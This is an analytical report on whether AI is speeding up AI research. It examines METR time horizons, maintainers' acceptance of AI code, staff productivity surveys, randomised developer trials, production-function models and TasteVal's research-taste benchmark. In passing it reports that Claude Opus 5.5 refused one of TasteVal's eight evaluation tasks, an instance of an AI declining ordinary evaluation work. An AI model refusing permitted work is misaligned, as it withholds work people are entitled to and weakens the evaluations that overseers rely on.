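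Researchers have also disagreed about how much AI that succeeds on such tests would speed up their own work. In 2024, Owen asked researchers about AI that could solve the kind of research-engineering problems used in benchmarks. One answer implied a speed-up of up to 2.5 times, while another implied a gain of only a few per cent.

Several benchmarks, including RE-Bench, set problems of this kind. OpenAI built two of them: MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions from Kaggle, and PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published machine-learning papers. They resemble AI research more closely than ordinary programming tests do, but someone else has already chosen the question and decided what a good answer looks like. Chan and colleagues add that AI R&D benchmarks saturate quickly and don't measure how much of the work companies have automated.

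RE-Bench already provides a partial test of the researchers' question. Opus 4.6 came close to the top score on METR's version in February 2026, but in June METR concluded that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. Models can therefore score near-perfectly on short research-engineering problems while much research still needs people. Because the time-horizon estimate was so uncertain, METR had to base its June conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

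### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

A more direct way to check the time horizon is to examine the quality of the work counted as successful. METR grades most tasks with a program, but in a real software project, maintainers decide which changes to accept. They care whether a change works, whether others can read it, and whether it fits the rest of the code.

METR (2025) first looked at this on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed some of the resulting changes and found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

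In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them which changes were AI-written. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Because reviewers can be fussy or inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR scaled the AI results to account for this. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI changes was still 24 percentage points below the rate at which those changes passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

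METR converted both standards into 50% horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two standards rank the models differently and also give them different horizons. GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers, who objected more often to the quality of its code. The correlation between the two columns on a log scale is about 0.6, but it drops to about 0.2 without the oldest model. These horizons are rough and come from a benchmark with few long tasks, so the ranking could change with more data. METR considers only the gap in horizon length between the two standards robust.

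How much the gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A constant sixfold gap, like Sonnet 4.5's, equals about 2.6 doublings. It would delay any milestone by about 17 months at the long-run rate of growth, or 8 months at the rate since 2024, but would not otherwise change the forecasts. A widening gap would undermine them much more. The study's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the gap is constant or widening, because the 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to +2 months.

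The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Each had one attempt, without the chance to respond to the reviewer that a human contributor would normally get. METR expects better instructions to prevent many of the complaints about style. The maintainers' horizon is best read as how much a model could do without anyone sending the work back, which matters a great deal if the aim is to remove people from the process.

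Benchmark designers have since tried to build the maintainers' standards into the score. The coding company Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark, and they spent over 40 hours on each task, according to the company's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist: the change must behave correctly, break nothing else and follow the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 with the best score in its comparison, 49.1%.

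That figure is weak evidence of progress since METR's study, because the tasks are different and much harder. FrontierCode also still uses a checklist that a maintainer wrote in advance as a stand-in for the maintainer's decision on the finished code. But this is a closer stand-in than tests alone, and training a model to do well on FrontierCode would at least train it for some of the qualities that maintainers want.

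### What a trial of the time horizon would look like

Even if the horizon measured good work perfectly, using it to predict faster research would still require the trial-level evidence that medical researchers require. That evidence would have to show, across many interventions, that those that raise the horizon more also speed up research more.

An intervention here must be something that one group receives and a comparable group doesn't. For example, a company could give a new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the rest kept the old one. The difference between the two models' horizons would be the effect on the surrogate. The difference in what the two groups of teams achieved over the next few months would be the effect on the true outcome, or at least on something much closer to it. The intervention could also be a new training method or better software for running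 the same model as an agent.

It would be important for a validation study to include several ways of lengthening a model's time horizon. A company might train the model on thousands of problems like METR's, or make it better at noticing its own mistakes. Both could add the same number of hours, but there is little reason to expect them to benefit research equally. Similarly, drugs that improved cholesterol by the same amount did not always bring the same health benefit, and researchers found this only because they tested drugs that worked in different ways.

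Each comparison, however large, provides only one data point for the trial-level calculation. The closest to such a comparison so far is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. At the time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified.

Comparing successive model releases gives only an individual-level association, with models in place of patients. Horizons have risen with each generation, and so have the amount of code that AI writes and the productivity gains that staff report. But over the same period companies also bought more computing power, hired more people and got used to the tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer horizons on automation from the effects of these other changes.

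Steady growth creates high correlations by itself. Take two measures that have nothing to do with each other, and suppose that each rises by one unit per model generation, give or take random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. Over eight generations, the steady rise contributes a variance of $(8^2 - 1)/12 = 5.25$ to each measure, and the noise contributes 1. The correlation between them will be around

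$$\frac{5.25}{5.25 + 1} = 0.84.$$

The correlation should disappear if we compare the changes from one generation to the next instead, because an unusually big step in one measure doesn't go with a big step in the other. Anyone who claims that horizons predict research speed ought to show that the relationship also holds for these changes.

Even without a time trend, AI measures tend to correlate with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often produced rankings as similar as those from two tests of the same ability. So a correlation between the time horizon and a test of research skill would be weak evidence that the horizon measures research skill in particular, since the horizon might correlate just as strongly with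 a reading-comprehension test.

### How little eight comparisons can show

Imagine that companies did run the right experiments, and that after several years there were eight independent comparisons with a correlation of 0.9 between the gain in horizon and the gain in research output. That sounds like a strong result, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. To see how uncertain it is, statisticians convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

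$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 1.47, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8 - 3}} = 0.45.$$

The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.60 to 2.35, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.53 and 0.98 and an $R^2$ between about 0.29 and 0.96.

The right decision would be very different at the two ends of that range. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, the eval was almost useless at an $R^2$ of 0.3 but could settle nearly a third of changes at 0.9. Researchers who observed the same correlation of 0.9 would need about 34 independent comparisons to be confident that $R^2$ was above 0.65, the level that bone density passed in 50 trials.

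Real comparisons would probably be less informative than this. Two models from one company share much of their training data and many of their methods, so a test of one partly repeats a test of the other. The horizon also measures small differences imprecisely. METR estimated it at 214 minutes (117 to 480) for GPT-5 and 320 minutes (170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models faced the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise than the overlapping ranges suggest, but METR still advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. As with product evals, this noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is.

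Collecting 34 good comparisons may also take so long that AI is already doing most of the research by then. The comparisons would come mainly from models that assist people, so they might not apply to models that replace people.

### What METR stands by

METR makes many of these criticisms itself. In the January note, it warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to sort out. To estimate a research speed-up from a horizon, one would have to know how much time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand. METR suggests getting this from screen recordings or coding tool logs.

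The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who knew the project well would be faster. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. None has the model work with a person over several rounds, so it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean.

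Some work also requires a success rate far above 50%. METR thinks that certain tasks are worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than the whole current set. Even the 80% horizon is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it about tenfold by ignoring how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. However, most of the alternative curves that METR tried would raise the 80% estimate.

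Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but for visual computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Research strategy could also lag behind software, but nobody has measured a horizon for it.

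Time horizons can also overstate real ability because AI companies train their models on problems that a computer can grade, and METR's tasks are of this type. To avoid this, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on, which is hard, according to the January note. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for measuring progress in 2025, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. Companies were already working to improve those skills for commercial reasons. A model that learned to solve one or two more of the 14 would have had a noticeably longer time horizon, even if it had improved at nothing else.

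METR argues that the growth rate matters more than any model's exact horizon and is hard to get badly wrong. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so misjudging the length of some tasks by a factor of two or three barely changes the growth rate. It also makes no real difference whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. METR therefore stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months in the January note.

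The argument is convincing for 2019 to 2024, when models crossed most of that range. It is weaker for the recent acceleration, which depends on the longest tasks. Most of those tasks have no measured human completion times, and the note includes a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged their lengths, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The argument also covers only how fast models are improving at tasks like METR's, not their effect on research itself. METR has begun to study that effect inside the companies, and now lists an assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, dated October 2026, beside its time-horizon chart.

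## Productivity: what researchers report and what trials measure

A longer time horizon speeds up AI research only if people get more research done with the better model. *Uplift* is the usual word for the change in a researcher's or developer's output that comes from using AI. As indicators of uplift, companies publish the share of their code that AI writes and employees' estimates of how much more they get done with AI. Outside researchers have also measured it in randomised trials with software developers.

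### AI's share of the code

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The figure covers code that engineers have approved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put his company's share at 80% in an interview that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites.

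Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counts lines that reach production and that its records attribute to Claude. The records have gaps, and some of the other lines come from ordinary code generators, so people write less than 20% of the code by hand. Counting scripts and experimental code as well, Anthropic's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90% or more.

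None of these percentages shows whether anyone gets more done. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. AI's share is 80% if it now writes 80 of those lines, which leaves output unchanged, and also if it adds 400 lines to the engineer's 100, which makes output five times as large.

Anthropic's data look more like the second case. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

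Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold rise is still informative. Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and that coding used to take half the time. Even if coding became instantaneous, people could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means they are also putting far more code into each project, presumably because it helps. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

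Others at METR disagree. The argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people will merge code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Many Anthropic staff also thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had only reached parity by mid-2026.

Another reason for caution about line counts is that they include buggy code and omit the time people spend fixing it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers at other companies. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than output.

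Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's R&D in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. This share is much lower than Claude's share of the company's code and more relevant to automation, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast the research goes.

### What staff report

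When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and pointed to earlier research in which people answered similar questions badly.

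In March 2026 Anthropic ran a larger poll, asking 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, a stronger model it was then using internally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

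"Four times as much" could mean several things. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the most literal meaning is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood, a safety research organisation, considers this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55 times. A weaker reading is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This could easily be true even if AI added little, because people with AI choose tasks that AI is good at.

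METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. One question, about speed, asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, for instance how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without AI but may not matter much to the project.

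Anthropic has a more impressive example of the same problem. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them among the work that wouldn't have been done without Claude, so counting them as four years of saved labour would greatly overstate how much sooner the company finishes its next model.

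Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people in METR's survey reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own employees, who know the research on this kind of error, gave lower estimates than any other group. The sample also wasn't random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools.

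### Trials with and without AI

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programmers faster, but they used artificial tasks or counted output such as lines of code, which AI can inflate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial designed to avoid both problems by fixing a list of real tasks before deciding which ones could involve AI. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

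Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and they most often used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

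Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut task time by 20%, an error of about 40 percentage points.

That result describes early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code unusually well, so it is a poor guide to the effect of current models. It still matters for interpreting the staff surveys, because people who had just done the same kind of work with and without AI were wrong even about the direction of the effect. People are less likely to imagine a fourfold gain than a 20% gain when there is none, but this error is a good reason not to take the size of survey estimates literally.

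METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

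The estimates now point towards a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable and probably too small. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Holding back even a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has six tasks that AI shortens from 5 hours to 4.5, and four that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds a saving of 10%. Across all ten, the time falls from 110 hours to 35, a saving of 68%. (The 68% would in turn exaggerate the value of AI if the developer would never have attempted the four long tasks by hand.)

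The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because the people and tasks that benefit most are the first to drop out. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

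Other designs have their own weaknesses. METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. It could also hand out fixed tasks, but these would be less realistic. In the same month, METR (2026) tried a design without a comparison group. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This method takes little effort, but it covers only the tasks people chose to give to Claude, and the time without AI is a model's guess.

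Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran separate randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. *Comprehension Audits* reports that AI did not significantly improve the developers' efficiency on average and left them worse at understanding and debugging the code. A trial that times single tasks would not detect this loss, which could slow later work.

### From faster tasks to faster research

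Even a perfect measurement of task time would leave open how much faster the whole project goes. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. A 100-day project then takes 8 days for that part and 20 for the rest, or 28 days in total, which is a speed-up of $1/0.28 \approx 3.6$. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be only 5.

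The remaining work may also grow. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code, and that employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. If extra reviewing raised the human part of the example from 20 days to 30, the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. On the other hand, researchers can switch to projects that are mostly coding, which the formula doesn't allow for.

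Computing power is another limit. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, it takes a week however quickly someone wrote the code. Researchers with more time can partly make up for scarce chips by planning experiments better, a saving that the compute multiplier measures. The dispute is over how far this can go, and two production functions from economics show what is at stake. Let $L$ be how many times faster the staff work and $C$ the amount of computing for experiments, with both equal to 1 before AI. Redwood Research favours a Cobb-Douglas function,

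$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

in which faster work always helps, though by less and less. Another possibility is a CES function (constant elasticity of substitution), which can make labour and computing harder to substitute for each other. One version, with the same weights, is

$$\text{research speed} = \frac{1}{0.55/L + 0.45/C}.$$

With $C$ fixed at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, and computing is the part that never gets faster. For modest gains the two functions give similar answers, but they diverge later:

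| Staff work faster by | Research speed, Cobb-Douglas | Research speed, this CES function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |

Today's companies are no further than the top rows of the table, so their data can't easily show which function is right, but forecasts of full automation depend on the bottom row.

Research is also only part of AI progress. Redwood Research attributes about a third of progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't directly provide. By its estimate, staff who really worked four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 1.75 times. The exponents in this estimate are uncertain. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and these would give speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1 times.

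Estimates of how much uplift would double the pace of AI progress vary even more. Redwood Research estimates about 5.3 times and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8. Anthropic said doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 times if the staff poll's fourfold gain is the baseline. Under the CES function above, no amount of uplift would be enough without more compute for experiments, because progress could never exceed 1.8 times its old pace.

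### How close each measure comes

In late 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of progress at Anthropic directly. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also used staff surveys and interviews, so its estimate isn't a fully independent check on them. Still, a doubling is well below the fourfold gain that staff reported in March and far below the eightfold rise in code, as one would expect from Amdahl's law and limited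 computing power.

Of the three indicators, randomised measurement comes closest to the outcome, because it alone compares work done with AI to similar work done without it. But METR's trials covered only short programming tasks on open-source projects. They left out choosing what to study, waiting for experiments and working in a team, and the second trial also lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. A survey about value can cover all of a researcher's work, including the choice of tasks, but it depends on how well people can imagine a month without AI. The share of AI-written code is the easiest of the three to collect and the furthest from the outcome. At 80% or more, it also has little room to rise, however much faster research becomes.

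METR has suggested a survey that would include something like a trial. Researchers would ask people how much money they would want for giving up AI for a month, and then actually take it away from some of them. At present, the median respondent says they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI, but no respondent has had to give up any.

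## Choosing experiments and finishing research projects

Even if computing power limits AI research, a team can make more progress by choosing better experiments. *Research taste* is the skill of deciding which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported that the best AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Models did much worse when other researchers gave them whole projects that year.

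### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so that no model can have seen a solution. They published one example task that is not part of the test. The researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model is trained on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model then predicts clean text in each language.

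The model under test is the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words and interprets the result but may not write code. A second AI agent, the Coder, turns the description into a program, runs it and reports what happened, without giving advice. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts directed the same Coder and had no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's baseline.

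An attempt ends once its experiments have used 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or after 120 hours have passed in total. Time spent thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so careful planning can save computing time. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data after each experiment, but the final result comes from a held-out test set that it never sees.

### From scores to a compute multiplier

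The *compute multiplier* is the amount of experimental compute a reference researcher needs to reach a result, divided by the amount the researcher being measured needs to reach the same result. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model had already reached 1 after 20, the multiplier is $40/20 = 2$. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a lower score, which the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is $10/40 = 0.25$. A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its six attempts at each task and then over the tasks.

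This works only for models near the expert's level. All models that finish below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, and a model that beats the expert's final score would get no credit for the margin. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multiples of the expert.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the 20 models, with a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. At the lower end of the interval, the model would be only slightly more efficient than the expert. However, the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets the average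 of a model's attempts against the best human attempt at each task.

### Two trends from the same attempts

Jaffe and Sherburn also calculate a *performance multiplier*, which ignores how much computing an attempt needed and compares only the final scores. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the expert's as 1. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
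|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), which is more than four times as fast. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change of pace. Whether progress appears to have sped up therefore depends on which measure is used.

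The likely reason is that experiments have diminishing returns. Early ones improve the score a lot and later ones improve it a little, so near the end of the expert's attempt a small gain in score takes many hours of computing. Suppose an expert scores 0.4 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and that the final scores of new models double every 14.6 months without any change of pace:

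| Model's final score | When the expert reached that score | Compute multiplier | Months since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 hours | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 0.25 | 14.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 | 19.3 |

The compute multiplier takes 14.6 months to double the first time, 2.5 months the second time and 2.2 months the third, even though the final scores keep growing at the same rate.

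These numbers are invented, but the real ones follow a similar pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about tenfold and the final score tripled. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose by only 63%. Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the results as if the attempts had stopped sooner, when scores were still climbing steeply. The recent compute trend slowed and the performance trend sped up, as expected if diminishing returns explain much of the difference.

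Some of the acceleration may still reflect a real change in how models work. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and then just adjusted its settings. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still improving, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

### Which scale to use

Both scales are valid, and the better choice depends on the true outcome. If that outcome is the pace of AI progress, the compute multiplier has more useful units. Under the CES function used earlier for research speed, staff who work 100 times as fast make research only 2.2 times as fast. If better-chosen experiments also made compute 2.3 times as productive, research would be about 5 times as fast. This assumes that a company's large experiments would benefit as much as TasteVal's small ones, which nobody has shown.

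The final score is more relevant to whether AI can find better methods than people can. By that measure, Opus 5.5 is 14% ahead of the expert.

The choice of scale matters a great deal for forecasts. If recent trends continued for another year, the compute multiplier would grow by a factor of 16 and the performance multiplier by a factor of 1.8. The two scales rank the models in nearly the same order, so showing that higher-scoring models do better research would not settle which trend to extrapolate. There is no estimate of how much doubling the compute multiplier affects research, whereas doctors know roughly how much a given fall in blood pressure cuts the risk of stroke.

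Forecasters can still use the number, because their models need an estimate of how fast taste improves and have so far relied on expert judgment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent compute trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone is enough to keep AI progress accelerating, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that the trend will continue and that the parts of taste they didn't measure are improving just as quickly.

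### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal's largest omission is the choice of problem. Most people, including Jaffe and Sherburn, would count this as part of research taste, but TasteVal gives every Researcher the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that if models are learning to choose problems more slowly than to choose experiments, forecasts based on TasteVal will overestimate the speed of progress.

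The tasks also come with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this harder version, and they might have done worse on it too.

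A third objection is that a model can do well without having an original idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by how new their methods were. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts. Some of the better ones changed a part substantially, but none contained a part that was new to the literature. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave recent models an optimisation problem and no internet access. The models chose very different experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

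The human experts didn't invent anything in TasteVal either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% followed known recipes and 8% changed a part. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for much invention, or the tasks may not reward it. In either case, a good TasteVal score isn't evidence that a model can invent new methods, and a lack of inventions is at most weak evidence that it can't.

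The experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one, a skill that matters in any project. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

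### Predicting which idea will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill separately on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. Each model read an experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores, and predicted that experiment's score. An error of 1 means the prediction was off by as much as the score typically changed between experiments.

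Predicting no change in score gives an average error of 0.61. No model could get much below 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. The best models are now about halfway between the two. The error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and at that rate models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. This improvement is far slower than one might expect from a compute multiplier that doubles every three months, so models must be getting more efficient partly in other ways.

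In other tests, models judge or propose whole ideas, and the tests differ in what counts as a right answer. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, had eleven leading models sort management research pitches into four levels of quality. The models did barely better than chance. Models trained on journals' decisions about which papers to publish did much better and also beat human experts. So models can learn this kind of judgment from examples, but they learn to predict editors' decisions, which are themselves a surrogate for the value of the research.

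*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the right general direction but fell far short on the specific approach. A weakness of this comparison is that it counts an excellent idea as a miss if nobody pursued it. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, uses the preferences of AI safety researchers instead. Of these tests, only TasteVal's compares a model's judgment with the result of an actual experiment.

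### Rediscovering a human training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to complete research, in which Epoch AI gave models a problem that people had recently solved. The human solution was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide when it was finished.

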